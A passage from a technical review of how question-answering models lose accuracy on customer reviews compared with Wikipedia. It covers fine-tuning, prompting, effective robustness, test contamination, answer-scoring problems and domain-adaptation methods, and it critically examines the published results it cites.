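In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) avoided the problem by leaving the model unchanged. They froze T5, a text-generating language model, and trained only a short sequence of extra input vectors on SQuAD. The frozen and fully fine-tuned versions scored almost the same on SQuAD. On TextbookQA, which uses questions from school textbooks, the frozen version scored 66.8 F1 and the fine-tuned one 54.3. On the other five datasets, the differences ranged from 1.2 points in favour of freezing to 1.8 points against it, and nearly cancelled out. The TextbookQA result suggests that fine-tuning can do harm, but the other results suggest that it usually didn't. Training so few parameters also limits how well a model can learn SQuAD's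 shortcuts, so the gain on TextbookQA may not come from preserving the model's original features.

Other evidence suggests that later training can overwrite useful features. When Yogatama and colleagues took a SQuAD-trained BERT and trained it to compare sentences, its SQuAD score fell quickly. The new task had its own head, so the features must have changed. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) reports that, for models that learned sentiment from Amazon reviews, training the head first changed the features less and improved accuracy on unfamiliar text. But classifying sentiment is simpler than marking a span, and those models started from reviews instead of moving to them. Feature damage is a possible cause of the loss on reviews, but it has not been tested directly.

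### Are opinions the problem?

Bjerva and colleagues argue that models do badly on SubjQA because they don't account for how people express opinions. Their main evidence is that BERT's gains from fine-tuning differed by up to 23.4 points between factual and subjective questions, though most of that difference could come from learning to abstain. The difference between factual and subjective answers was almost as large, at up to 23.0 points.

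The difference in gains is also hard to interpret because they don't give the two groups' scores before fine-tuning. The group that gained less may have started higher.

Bjerva and colleagues also built a model that learns two tasks together, finding the answer and predicting whether the text is subjective. It averaged 76.3 F1, compared with 74.1 for the best ordinary fine-tuned model. The reported gains are 14.3 points on factual questions and only 3.6 on subjective ones, although this training should help most with subjective questions if trouble with opinions were holding models back. Bjerva and colleagues suggest that existing methods already suit factual questions. That would explain high scores on those questions, but it explains a large further gain less well.

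The reported gains are also inconsistent. The gain over all questions is an average over both groups, so it must lie between their two gains, but the reported figure of 2.05 points is lower than either. These figures are therefore poor evidence for any explanation.

Muttenthaler found no significant benefit from training BERT on extra tasks, such as predicting subjectivity, alongside SubjQA. He thinks one of the extra tasks may have been impossible to learn. The subjectivity labels could be the problem, since a BERT classifier that Bjerva and colleagues trained to predict them was right only 63% of the time on SubjQA. About 73% of the dataset's questions are subjective, so if the test set had the same mix, labeling every question subjective would have been more accurate.

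A model can lose accuracy on reviews even when the questions are mostly factual. On short questions of this kind, BERT-Large scored about 10 points lower on Amazon reviews than on new Wikipedia articles. Opinions in the reviews may have made the facts harder to find, but a model didn't have to interpret them to answer most of the questions.

Opinions could still account for some of the much larger loss on SubjQA. But subjective questions in SubjQA also tend to start with "how", share few words with their answers, and have clauses as answers. Any of these traits could make a question harder for a SQuAD-trained model, whether or not it asks for an opinion. The mix of domains also matters, because fine-tuned BERT's scores on subjective questions varied by domain. A fair test would compare factual and subjective questions about the same reviews, all answerable and with similar wording and answer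 lengths.

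## Do larger language models still lose accuracy on reviews?

Most of the models discussed so far are small by today's standards and were trained on SQuAD. Large language models such as GPT and Claude can answer questions about a passage without that training, by following instructions. Nobody seems to have published scores for the leading models of 2026 on SubjQA or on the Amazon reviews in SQuADShifts, so we don't know whether they still lose accuracy there.

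Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) tested over 350 models on 16 datasets in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*. Larger fine-tuned models did no better on unfamiliar data than their SQuAD scores would predict. Models that answered from a prompt, without fine-tuning, did better than predicted.

### Effective robustness

Comparing drops in accuracy can mislead, because models with higher SQuAD scores tend to lose fewer points on reviews anyway. Effective robustness corrects for this. It is a model's score on unfamiliar data minus the score that its SQuAD result would predict, going by the trend among ordinary fine-tuned models. If $t$ is the function that describes the trend,

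$$\text{effective robustness}=\text{F1}_{\text{new}}-t(\text{F1}_{\text{SQuAD}})$$

For example, the line Miller and colleagues fitted for Amazon reviews predicts an F1 of about 74 for a model that scores 90 on SQuAD and about 61 for one that scores 80. The table applies that line to three hypothetical models.

| Model | SQuAD | Amazon | Drop | Predicted Amazon score | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
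| A | 90 | 74 | 16 | 74 | 0 |
| B | 80 | 61 | 19 | 61 | 0 |
| C | 80 | 69 | 11 | 61 | +8 |

Model A loses fewer points than model B, but both score exactly as expected, so neither is more robust than the other. Model C is the most robust of the three, yet model A still answers review questions more accurately. Effective robustness is therefore useful for studying what helps models stay accurate on new text, but the review score itself is a better guide for choosing a model to use on reviews.

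Awadalla and colleagues fitted their trends on a logit scale, which replaces a score $p$, written as a fraction, with $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Like the probit scale, it spreads out scores near 100, so a rise from 90 to 95 is nearly as large as a rise from 80 to 90.

### What made no difference among fine-tuned models

The 15 datasets other than SQuAD included all four SQuADShifts sets and ranged from film plots to medical articles. Nearly all the models had lower average scores on these datasets than on SQuAD.

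Awadalla and colleagues compared models that process a passage in both directions (like BERT), models that process it from left to right (like GPT), and models that combine the two designs. When they added the same span-picking layer to each kind and fine-tuned the models on SQuAD, all three kinds were equally robust. The comparison isn't perfect, because the models had been pretrained on different text.

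To test the effect of size, they compared larger and smaller versions of BERT and of GPT-2, keeping the design and pretraining text the same within each family. Size had little relation to effective robustness. However, the largest GPT-2 has less than two billion parameters, so this result is weak evidence about fine-tuning models a hundred times larger. They also tested OPT, a model with 175 billion parameters, but they prompted it instead of fine-tuning it.

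Adapters and similar methods, which train only a small number of parameters, made models neither more nor less robust than full fine-tuning. This fits most of Lester and colleagues' results with a frozen T5, where only one of six datasets showed a large benefit. RXF and FreeLB, which train a model to cope with small disturbances to its input, gave no noticeable improvement either. Awadalla and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers saw benefits from these methods because they tested them on other tasks.

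Random variation between training runs is unlikely to have hidden a large effect, because six copies of RoBERTa-Large, fine-tuned with different starting values and data orders, were about equally robust.

All these findings are averages over the 15 datasets, and Awadalla and colleagues show the Amazon results only as a plot. They report similar trends on most individual datasets, and Amazon is not among the exceptions they discuss. We can reasonably apply the findings to Amazon reviews, but these averages don't show how many points any particular model lost there.

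### Why prompted models did better than expected

A language model can answer a question without any change to its parameters. Zero-shot prompting gives it only the passage and the question, while in-context learning adds a few worked examples (one or four from SQuAD in this study). With both methods, models scored well above the trend for fine-tuned models on the other datasets.

The best fine-tuned model on SQuAD and the best model using in-context learning were about equally accurate on the other datasets, but the fine-tuned model was more than 10 points better on SQuAD. So in 2022, prompting reduced the gap mainly because prompted models did worse on Wikipedia questions.

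Fine-tuning a model to write out its answer instead of marking a span falls between these two approaches. Models trained this way kept some of the robustness of prompted ones, especially if they were trained on only a few examples. Among those, GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo, both with over a billion parameters, were more robust than the smaller models. Size may have helped, but Awadalla and colleagues couldn't separate its effect from that of the models' design.

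They then trained GPT models on between 16 and 1,024 SQuAD examples. With more examples, the models became more accurate on SQuAD but lost effective robustness, plausibly because the extra training taught them patterns that work better on SQuAD than on other datasets.

If so, how much prompting helps on reviews should depend on the questions. The Amazon questions in SQuADShifts follow SQuAD's rules, so most of what a model learns from SQuAD is useful there, but on SubjQA that training is more likely to lower accuracy. Prompting may therefore help more on SubjQA than on the Amazon set, although this study did not test SubjQA.

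Awadalla and colleagues probably underestimated the accuracy of in-context learning, because they cut each test passage to 200 tokens for these models. This would have removed the answer from some long passages, but it matters less for the Amazon passages, which are as short as SQuAD's.

By 2024, a prompted model could beat fine-tuned ones on unfamiliar data. Fischer, Fürst and colleagues (2024), in *Question*, compared prompted language models with three small models fine-tuned on SQuAD 2.0. On SQuAD 2.0, the fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 82.4 F1 and Llama 3.1 70B, the best prompted model, scored 73.7. They also tested the models on 1,000 questions from each of five other datasets, and Llama beat all the fine-tuned models on three of the datasets.

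### Training early or late layers

The only recent SQuADShifts results come from a paper on a different topic, *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026). Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues mainly studied how unwanted behaviour, such as giving unsafe advice, spreads beyond the subject a model was trained on. They repeated the experiment with question answering to see whether the same pattern held.

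Researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters, on 2,048 SQuAD examples. They changed only a few consecutive layers in each run and varied the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. After each run, they tested the model on 256 questions from SQuAD, 256 from each SQuADShifts set, and 256 from each set in XQuAD, a version of SQuAD in other languages.

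The runs reached different scores on SQuAD, and Mukherjee and colleagues fitted lines that relate those scores to the scores on the other sets, using the probit scale:

$$\Phi^{-1}(F_{\text{new}})\approx\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(F_{\text{SQuAD}})$$

Here $F$ is F1 as a fraction, $\beta$ is the slope and $\alpha$ sets the height of the line. The lines fitted well, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.9 in 16 of 22 cases. Training the earliest layers gave the steepest slope, and the slope fell almost steadily as training moved to later layers.

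A steeper slope means that a given difference in SQuAD score goes with a larger difference on the new text. The accuracy a model loses also depends on the height of the line, so a steeper slope doesn't by itself mean a smaller loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training early layers gives a slope of 0.9 with $\alpha=-0.3$, and training late layers gives a slope of 0.6 with $\alpha=0$.

| F1 on SQuAD | F1 on new text, early layers trained | F1 on new text, late layers trained |
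|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62 | 66 |
| 84 | 72 | 72 |
| 90 | 80 | 78 |

In this example, training early layers gives a steeper slope, so it does better on the new text only for runs that score above 84 on SQuAD, and worse for runs below that. With a steeper slope, a poor learning rate that lowers the SQuAD score would also lower the score on the new text more.

Mukherjee and colleagues plot the slopes and F1 scores but don't give a number for Amazon, so their experiment doesn't show precisely how many points Qwen lost on reviews. The test sets are also small. Miller and colleagues had margins of about ±0.6 points with 7,938 questions, and the same calculation with 256 questions would give more than ±3 points. The small test sets affect the slopes less, because every run answered the same questions.

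Even so, the result adds to Awadalla and colleagues' findings on adapters. LoRA, one of the methods they tested, trains few parameters but usually spreads the changes over the whole network. In the unsafe-advice experiments, using LoRA across all layers hardly changed the slope, while training only late layers lowered it. Which layers change may therefore matter more than how many parameters change. For question answering, the evidence comes from a single model far smaller than the leading ones.

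### Evidence from other kinds of extraction

Two groups published results in 2026 that seem to disagree about whether training carries over to new kinds of text. Neither used customer reviews.

In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, Hossain and Karmaker (2026) gave models two texts about the same thing and had them copy out the clauses that agree, those that conflict, and those with information found in only one text. The texts were news articles, political writing and peer reviews of academic papers. They fine-tuned Qwen-3-8B on two of these domains and compared it with a version trained on all three.

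Leaving factual news out of the training data lowered F1 on factual news by 0.2 to 1.9 points, depending on the type of clause. Leaving out peer reviews lowered F1 on peer reviews by 4.8 to 6.7 points. Part of this difference may come from the design, because the training data without factual news still included political news, some of it from the same source, but nothing else in the training data resembled peer reviews.

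The model also did much better on peer reviews than it had before any training, as the F1 scores in this table show.

| Clauses to copy from peer reviews | No training | Trained on the other two domains | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| In agreement | 39.3 | 53.0 | 59.6 |
| In conflict | 18.9 | 46.3 | 51.1 |
| Only in the first review | 57.1 | 70.2 | 75.5 |
| Only in the second review | 53.7 | 70.2 | 75.6 |

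Training without any peer reviews gave between two-thirds and 85% of the improvement from training on all three domains. The model evidently learned mostly how to do the task, and that carried over to peer reviews.

Sharif, Vosoughi and Singh (2026), in *Improving Information Extraction with Learned Queries*, trained a small model to write questions about medical documents. Other language models, which they left unchanged, then used the questions to extract information from the documents. The researchers also tried the question writer on three non-medical datasets, using 500 examples. The table gives the F1 of the extracted information, averaged over the models that extracted it.

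| Documents | 4B writer, untrained | 4B writer, trained | 8B writer, untrained | 8B writer, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocEE (long, detailed documents) | 46.5 | 55.3 | 49.2 | 56.7 |
| MUC4 (news) | 57.5 | 57.3 | 58.6 | 59.9 |
| GENEVA (short, simple texts) | 59.1 | 52.8 | 58.3 | 52.9 |

The trained writer's more targeted questions led to fewer wrong answers but more missed ones. This improved results on DocEE, made little difference on MUC4, and hurt results on GENEVA, where each type of information often has several answers.

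The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they use different baselines. Hossain and Karmaker compare training on another domain with training on the target domain, while Sharif and colleagues compare it with no training. Hossain and Karmaker's peer-review results are also gains when compared with no training, and they are larger than the gains Sharif and colleagues report.

Peer reviews contain opinions, as customer reviews do, but they are longer, more formal and written by experts, so the larger accuracy loss on peer reviews only hints that opinionated text needs its own training examples. Sharif and colleagues' results suggest that rewriting a shopper's vague question into more specific ones might improve or worsen the answers a model finds.

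The text closest to customer reviews in the study is a set of posts from online health forums. On these posts, questions from the 8B question-writing model led to an F1 of 46.1 before training and 52.5 after, compared with 55.6 for questions written by experts. The model's training included forum posts, so these results don't measure transfer to a new domain.

### What researchers have measured on customer reviews

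Recent tests on shopping data use different tasks or scoring methods. *EcomEval* (Xie, Liew and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 37 shopping tasks, many based on real customers' requests. GPT-4o scored 72.5 on the question-answering tasks and the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 66.9. These scores are percentages converted from grades of 0 to 3, which another language model assigned and people checked. They can't be compared with an F1 of 80.8 on Amazon reviews, and without a matching test on Wikipedia, we can't calculate a loss in accuracy.

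*eCeLLM* (2024) includes a test in which a model reads Amazon reviews and predicts whether they can answer a customer's question. The training data cover sports goods and tools, and one of the test sets covers mobile phones, so the test can measure the effect of moving from one product category to another. However, the model doesn't have to find the answer in the reviews, and the test uses no Wikipedia text.

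Copying exact phrases from reviews was still hard for prompted models in 2024. In *How Effectively Do LLMs Extract Feature-Sentiment Pairs from App Reviews?* (2024), GPT-4, given five examples, extracted the app features that reviewers mentioned with an F1 of 38.2%, counting only exact matches. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the low score may partly reflect disagreement about where a feature's name begins and ends.

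Most opinion research has focused on tasks other than answering questions from reviews. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed over 200 papers on eight tasks, such as detecting sentiment and sarcasm, but answering questions from reviews is not among them. *Exploring the Performance of Large Language Models on Subjective Span Identification Tasks* (2025) describes marking opinions in text as underexplored.

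Someone could fill the main gap fairly cheaply by running current models on SubjQA and SQuADShifts, since both are free to download. But two problems would make these models' scores harder to interpret than BERT's.

### Test questions in the training data

SQuAD has been on the web with its answers since 2016, as have SubjQA and SQuADShifts since 2020. The web text used to train a large language model may include some of these datasets. The model could then answer from memory, which would inflate its score.

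Memorised test answers could make the loss of accuracy on reviews look larger or smaller than it is. Suppose a model would score 80 on both Wikipedia and reviews if it had seen neither test. If it has memorised 20% of the SQuAD answers, its SQuAD score becomes $0.2\times100+0.8\times80$, or 84, and it appears to lose 4 points on reviews when it loses none. If its true scores are instead 80 and 70 and it has memorised 20% of both tests, the scores become 84 and 76, so a loss of 10 points looks like 8.

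SQuAD is older and much more widely used than the review datasets, so copies of it are probably more common on the web. That would tend to exaggerate the loss on reviews. But this is a guess that would have to be checked separately for each model.

Exposure to the datasets during pretraining also matters for the finding that prompted models are more robust. Awadalla and colleagues treat zero-shot models as having seen no SQuAD data, but some may have. Memorising only SQuAD would inflate their scores on it and make them look less robust, so it can't explain their advantage, but memorising answers from the other datasets could.

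A model may also have been trained on a passage without the questions about it. Nearly every language model, including BERT, was trained on Wikipedia, and some were probably trained on old Amazon reviews. A shop, however, would want answers from reviews its customers wrote last week. Testing with new questions about reviews posted after the model's training data was collected would avoid both kinds of exposure.

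### Free-form answers

BERT can only copy words from the passage, but a chatbot may rephrase the answer or put it in a full sentence. F1 and exact match penalise both.

In SubjQA, the reference answer to a question about whether a restaurant has a romantic vibe is "perfect for a date night". If a model replies "Yes, the reviewer calls it perfect for a date night", it includes all four reference words that F1 counts (articles like "a" are ignored), but the extra words lower its F1 to 0.67. The reply "Yes, it sounds romantic" gets an F1 of 0 because it shares no words with the reference, although it answers the question more directly.

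Llama 3.1 70B often found the right words but added others or left some out, even though Fischer and colleagues had told the models to be brief and had removed some of the surplus text. Half of the SQuAD 2.0 development questions have no answer, and Llama correctly declined 81.6% of those. Its overall scores therefore imply an F1 of about 66 on the answerable questions but an exact match of only 33. The same calculation gives 81 and 76 for the fine-tuned RoBERTa.

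Newer models follow SQuAD's format better, though not perfectly. *SAGE-QA* (Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke, 2026) tested two leading models on 10,000 SQuAD 2.0 questions. It first scored answers by exact match, then used another language model to judge whether those that didn't match meant the same as a reference.

| Model | Exact match | Score by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2 | 92.8 |
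| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.7 | 91.7 |

Judging answers by meaning raised scores by 5 to 8 points and reversed the ranking of the two models. In an example from Sekharan and colleagues, the reference answer is a round trip of at most 10 km through all the sites in Milan. An answer that describes the same trip as "visiting every site in Milan" gets an exact match score of 0, and its F1 would be 0.57 by the usual formula.

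Fine-tuning can teach a model the expected wording. Sekharan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, and its exact match score rose from 71.4 to 94.2, well above both leading models. Some of that gain must come from learning when to abstain and which words SQuAD's annotators would include. Training on SQuAD's short answers could lower the model's score on SubjQA, where the reference answers are much longer. Sekharan and colleagues tested only Wikipedia passages, so they can't show whether the gain carries over to reviews.

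A chatbot is likely to lose more points for its wording on SubjQA than on SQuAD. Many SQuAD questions ask for a name or a date, which there are few ways to rephrase, but there are many ways to say that a hotel's staff were friendly. A model that understood both kinds of text equally well could therefore get a lower F1 on reviews, and the difference would look like domain shift. Judging both sets of answers by meaning would remove much of this bias, if the judge is as reliable with opinions as with names and dates.

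## Which training methods narrow the gap?

Training a model on labelled review questions is the surest way to raise its scores on such questions, and about a thousand examples can be enough for a large gain. Methods that need no labelled reviews have helped less consistently, and most of the evidence for them comes from other kinds of text. Using a stronger pretrained model also helps a great deal and needs no new labels.

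### Training on labelled review questions

Developers usually fine-tune a language model on SQuAD, where it learns to mark answer spans, and then fine-tune it further on questions about reviews.

In their O'Reilly textbook chapter, Lewis Tunstall, Leandro von Werra and Thomas Wolf tested MiniLM, a small language model already fine-tuned on SQuAD 2.0. It scored 76.1 exact match and 79.5 F1 on SQuAD 2.0 but did far worse on SubjQA's electronics questions. After one pass through the 1,295 electronics training questions, its exact match on those questions was six times as high and its F1 had more than doubled.

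Exact match can't exceed 100, so a sixfold increase means the model started at 16.7 or lower. That is surprisingly low, since a program that always abstains would score about 33 on these test questions and Muttenthaler's SQuAD 2.0 model scored 65.5 on electronics. The textbook's scoring probably gave little or no credit for abstaining. If so, most of the improvement came from better answer spans, which makes this result more informative than an average over all questions. Exact match also grew much more than F1, as one would expect if the model was learning where SubjQA's annotators begin and end an answer.

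The three also trained a fresh MiniLM on the electronics questions without SQuAD. It did considerably worse than the model trained on both. They had expected problems with overfitting, where a model learns the peculiarities of a small training set, but the short training run may matter just as much. With 16 questions per step, one pass through 1,295 questions gives the model only 81 updates, which is very few for learning to mark answer spans from scratch.

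Another option is to train on both datasets at once. Muttenthaler did this with 15,228 SQuAD questions and 14,630 SubjQA questions, using three versions of DistilBERT. One had the usual output layer, and the other two had an extra network between DistilBERT and that layer. The table gives their F1 on SubjQA.

| Model | Trained on SubjQA | Trained on SubjQA and SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 76.49 | 76.13 |
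| With a highway layer | 76.57 | 75.37 |
| With a recurrent network | 76.93 | 75.79 |

Adding SQuAD lowered the score slightly every time. For a score near 76 on 4,075 questions, the margin of error is about 1.3 points, so none of these differences is convincing by itself, but there is no sign that SQuAD helped.

This is compatible with the textbook's result. Muttenthaler had about 11 times as many review questions and planned for three passes through them, or up to about 2,700 updates. With that much training on reviews, a model can learn to mark spans without SQuAD. SQuAD is much more useful when there are only a thousand or so review questions. The order of training may matter too, because a model trained on reviews last ends up with their style of answer, while mixed training keeps moving it back towards SQuAD's short spans. Neither experiment separates the effect of order from that of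 the amount of data.

Muttenthaler suggests that a model trained on the mixture might do well on both kinds of text, but he tested the mixed models only on SubjQA. A model that did well on both would suit a company that wants one model for its help pages and its reviews.

### Adding subjectivity labels

Bjerva and colleagues tried to get more out of the same review questions by using the subjectivity ratings that came with them. They extended FastQA, one of the older designs among their baselines, so that it learns to predict subjectivity as well as answer spans. The two tasks share most of the network. It turns the input features $\tilde X$ into a shared representation $H$, and two extra layers turn $H$ into a probability $S$ for each subjectivity label:

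$$H'=\text{BiLSTM}(\tilde X),\qquad H=\tanh(BH'^{\top})$$

$$S'=\text{ReLU}(W^1H),\qquad S=\text{softmax}(W^2S')$$

The BiLSTM processes the text in both directions, and $B$, $W^1$ and $W^2$ are matrices of trained weights. At each training step, the program picks one of the two tasks at random. Errors on either task change the shared layers, so learning to recognise opinions could in principle also help the model find them. The model needs the ratings only during training, so a shop could run it on new questions without rating them first.

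This model averaged 76.3 F1. Bjerva and colleagues' results show that it did not improve performance in every domain on both measures, although they write that it did. The table gives the change from ordinary fine-tuning.

| Domain | Change in F1 | Change in exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | +5.71 | +8.65 |
| Books | +4.06 | +6.67 |
| Movies | +3.08 | +5.84 |
| Hotels | +1.01 | +7.42 |
| Electronics | −0.01 | +7.26 |
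| Groceries | −1.57 | +2.20 |
| Average | +2.05 | +6.34 |

F1 stayed the same for electronics and fell for groceries. Oddly, exact match rose in every category, and by more than F1. In electronics, exact match rose by 7.3 points, while the credit for partly correct answers (F1 minus exact match) fell by the same amount.

If the model had only become better at finding where answers start and end, F1 would have risen too, because turning a partial match into an exact one raises both scores. Something must have cancelled those gains. The model may have abstained more often, which would earn it full marks on more unanswerable questions but lose the partial credit it used to get on answerable ones. This is only a guess, because Bjerva and colleagues don't report separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions.

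Muttenthaler tested the same idea in a larger set of experiments with DistilBERT. He added a subjectivity task, a task of identifying the review's domain, or both. In some runs each task got an equal share of the training steps, and in others question answering got two-thirds. The table gives the average F1 for each setup across the versions he tried.

| Tasks | Equal shares | Two-thirds on question answering |
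|---|---|---|
| Question answering only | 76.66 | 76.66 |
| With subjectivity | 76.46 | 76.69 |
| With domain | 76.27 | 76.40 |
| With both | 75.72 | 76.31 |

The best average score from training with extra tasks is only 0.03 points above that from training on question answering alone. Using more of the training steps for question answering usually helped, which suggests that the extra tasks mostly took steps away from it.

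He also tried attaching the correct subjectivity and domain labels to every token's vector in the last layer. F1 fell 11 points, to 65.6. A model can learn to ignore an unhelpful input, so the drop looks more like a training problem than evidence that the labels are harmful. Still, none of his experiments gives developers a reason to pay for subjectivity ratings. The gain that Bjerva and colleagues found may be specific to FastQA, a much smaller network with less language pretraining than BERT.

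### Training on more question-answering datasets

A developer without labelled reviews can still use other labelled datasets, many of which are free. Training on several kinds of text and question may make a model rely less on patterns that work for only one of them.

The 2019 MRQA shared task, a competition organised by Fisch and colleagues, tested how well question answering models handle datasets they weren't trained on. Ten teams trained models on the same six datasets: SQuAD, NewsQA, TriviaQA, SearchQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions. The organisers then tested the models on 12 other datasets, drawn from sources such as film plots, school exams and biomedical articles. The teams could check their models beforehand on sample questions from six of these 12 datasets, but they didn't know what the other six were.

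All 18 datasets used the same format, and every question had an answer in its passage. The organisers' baseline was a BERT-Large model trained on a shuffled mixture of up to 75,000 questions from each training dataset. The table compares the F1 scores of some entries.

| Entry | Pretrained model | Six training datasets | Twelve new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-Net (Baidu) | XLNet and ERNIE 2.0 | 84.1 | 72.5 |
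| Delphi (Apple) | XLNet | 82.3 | 70.8 |
| CLER (Fuji Xerox) | BERT-Large | 80.2 | 66.1 |
| Organisers' baseline | BERT-Large | 76.3 | 61.8 |
| Organisers' baseline | BERT-Base | 74.7 | 58.5 |
| HierAtt (Alexandria University) | BERT-Base, left unchanged | 71.1 | 56.1 |

D-Net won with an average 10.7 points above the BERT-Large baseline. Every team used the same training questions, so the variety of the data can't explain the differences between entries. The choice of pretrained model mattered most. The top three entries all used XLNet, and Fisch and colleagues report that switching from BERT-Large to XLNet alone gave a significant gain on both familiar and new datasets. HierAtt's team froze BERT-Base and trained only new layers on top of it, and the entry finished 2.4 points below the ordinary BERT-Base baseline. If fine-tuning badly damaged what BERT had learned in pretraining, freezing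 the model should have helped on the new datasets.

The teams also learned something about how to combine datasets:

- Shuffling questions from all six datasets together worked better than training on one dataset after another.
- Models did best on a new dataset after training on the one most similar to it.
- Apple's team got better results by using fewer questions from SearchQA and TriviaQA, since models trained on either of those did poorly almost everywhere.
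- They also gained up to 1.5 F1 points on new datasets by including examples without an answer.

The last result makes sense because the models had to read long passages in overlapping pieces. Every test question had an answer, but some of those pieces didn't contain it. Many of SubjQA's reviews are also too long for BERT to read at once, so the same training would probably help there.

Fisch and colleagues then tested how much a small set of labelled questions from the target dataset would help. They trained their BERT-Large baseline further on 674 to 2,948 sample questions for each of the six known test datasets, and average F1 rose by 4.6 points. Without this training, D-Net scored 11.5 points above the original baseline on those datasets, and it still beat the further-trained baseline on five of the six.

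On these datasets, a better pretrained model helped more than training on about a thousand target questions. The 4.6-point gain is much smaller than the 43.6 points that fine-tuning added on SubjQA. These models had already been trained on five datasets besides SQuAD, so they had less left to learn. They also faced no unanswerable questions, whereas learning to abstain accounts for much of the gain on SubjQA.

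None of the 18 datasets consists of customer reviews, but Miller and colleagues later tested several of the competition's models on the Amazon reviews in SQuADShifts. Delphi, the most accurate of them, scored above the trend for SQuAD-trained models, but its F1 of 87.7 was only half a point higher than the best of theirs. This is a small gain given that the five extra datasets offered about 430,000 more training questions.

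Many of the other models from the competition were no more robust than SQuAD-trained models with similar SQuAD scores. More varied training data can evidently help on reviews, but not reliably. Miller and colleagues don't establish why Delphi benefited and others didn't. Possible reasons are its examples without answers and its careful choice of training questions, but no one has tested either separately on the Amazon set.

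The extra datasets may be more useful for SubjQA, whose questions are less like SQuAD's. In TriviaQA, SearchQA and Natural Questions, people wrote the questions without seeing the passage, which is closer to how customers ask about a product. But these questions are still mainly about facts and have short answers, so training on them would not teach a model to mark a whole clause as an opinion.

### Further pretraining on unlabelled reviews

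Shops have far more reviews than labelled questions, and a model can learn from plain text. In further pretraining, a developer takes a pretrained model and continues its original training in predicting hidden words, but on text from the new domain. If $M$ is the set of hidden positions, $w_i$ the word at position $i$ and $\tilde w$ the review with those words hidden, training minimises

$$L=-\sum_{i\in M}\log p(w_i\mid\tilde w)$$

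For example, the model might see "the battery barely ___ a day" and learn to predict "lasts". After learning the language of reviews this way, the model learns question answering through fine-tuning on SQuAD.

Pan, Sheng and colleagues (2022), in *Task Transfer and Domain Adaptation for Zero-Shot Question Answering*, tested this with RoBERTa-Base, a model similar to BERT, on four domains, using no labelled questions from any of them. They also tried a different first step, training the model on labelled examples to mark names, such as those of actors or diseases, in text from the new domain. The table shows F1 after the final training on SQuAD 1.1.

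| Before SQuAD | Movies | News | Biomedical | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 67.1 | 57.0 | 58.0 | 42.0 |
| Further pretraining | 60.7 | 54.4 | 57.8 | 47.2 |
| Marking names | 68.0 | 56.0 | 58.9 | 42.7 |
| Both | 66.4 | 54.2 | 55.1 | 43.1 |

Further pretraining helped in one domain out of four, COVID-19 articles, and lowered the score on movies by 6.4 points. The gain on COVID-19 articles was large. Without using any labelled questions from that dataset, further pretraining closed about half the gap to a model trained on them, which scored 52.1.

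Pan and colleagues think the COVID-19 result may be so good because the model was pretrained on the same articles that the test questions came from. This is a weakness in a scientific test, but a shop could do the same with its own reviews, since it has them before customers ask about them. However, the model would also have to answer questions from reviews that arrive after pretraining.

The result for movies is more worrying for using this method on reviews. The pretraining text came from IMDB, a film website with many user reviews, while the test questions ask for facts such as which actor played a character. RoBERTa had already learned from Wikipedia, and Pan and colleagues suggest that training on new text made it forget some of what it needs for SQuAD-style questions. A shop's data would match better, because it would pretrain and test on the same kind of review.

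Answer length may also have played a part. In one of the paper's examples, the question is who plays the character Klaus Baudelaire. The model with further pretraining returned a whole sentence about the actor, while the model trained to mark names returned just "Liam Aiken". The paper's examples were chosen because the second model got them exactly right, so they don't show how often this happened. But if further pretraining leads to longer answers, it would lower scores on factual questions and might raise them on SubjQA, where the reference answers are long.

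Marking names gave gains of under one point in three domains and a loss of one point on news. With 755 questions in the movie set and 934 in the news set, differences this small could easily be due to chance. Marking names also suits reviews less well, since the answer to a question about a hotel's staff is rarely a name. Training a model to mark opinions would be a closer equivalent for reviews.

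While developing D-Net, Baidu's team tried extra pretraining on science questions and search results, but left it out of the winning system. In 2019, Hu Xu and colleagues applied further pretraining to questions about reviews, using a dataset that Bjerva and colleagues describe as small and not very diverse.

### Generating questions from unlabelled reviews

A model can also write its own training questions. The basic recipe has five steps:

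1. Train a question generator on SQuAD. It receives a passage and an answer, and learns to produce the question.
2. Pick possible answers in the unlabelled reviews, using a program that finds names, a classifier or another language model.
3. Have the generator write a question for each answer.
4. Filter out bad questions.
5. Train the question-answering model on the questions that remain, along with any real labelled ones.

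Step 4 matters because many generated questions either don't match their answers or ask about trivial facts. *Synthetic Question Value Estimation for Domain Adaptation of Question Answering* (Yue, Yao and Sun, 2022) describes two common filters. Alberti and colleagues (2019) have a question-answering model answer each generated question, and keep the question only if the model returns the original answer. Shakeri and colleagues (2020) keep the questions to which the generator gave a high probability.

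Both filters favour questions that are easy for existing models. Suppose the generator starts from "perfect for a date night" and produces "Does the restaurant have a romantic vibe?" A SQuAD-trained model may well fail to find the answer, in which case the first filter would discard the question. It would keep "What is the restaurant perfect for?", which a SQuAD-trained model can probably answer already. A model trained on the filtered data would then see plenty of review text but very few of the indirect questions that cause errors on SubjQA.

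Yue and colleagues designed a filter to avoid this problem. They trained a BERT model to estimate how useful each question would be for training. For question $l$, the estimate $v_l$ serves as the probability of selecting it, with $s_l=1$ if the program selects the question and 0 if it doesn't. The program fine-tunes a question-answering model on the selected questions, and measures how much its exact match changes on a small set of real labelled questions from the target domain. That change is the reward $r$. The filter's weights $\gamma$ then follow the gradient

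$$\nabla_\gamma L=-\mathbb{E}\left[r\,\nabla_\gamma\sum_l\big(s_l\log v_l+(1-s_l)\log(1-v_l)\big)\right]$$

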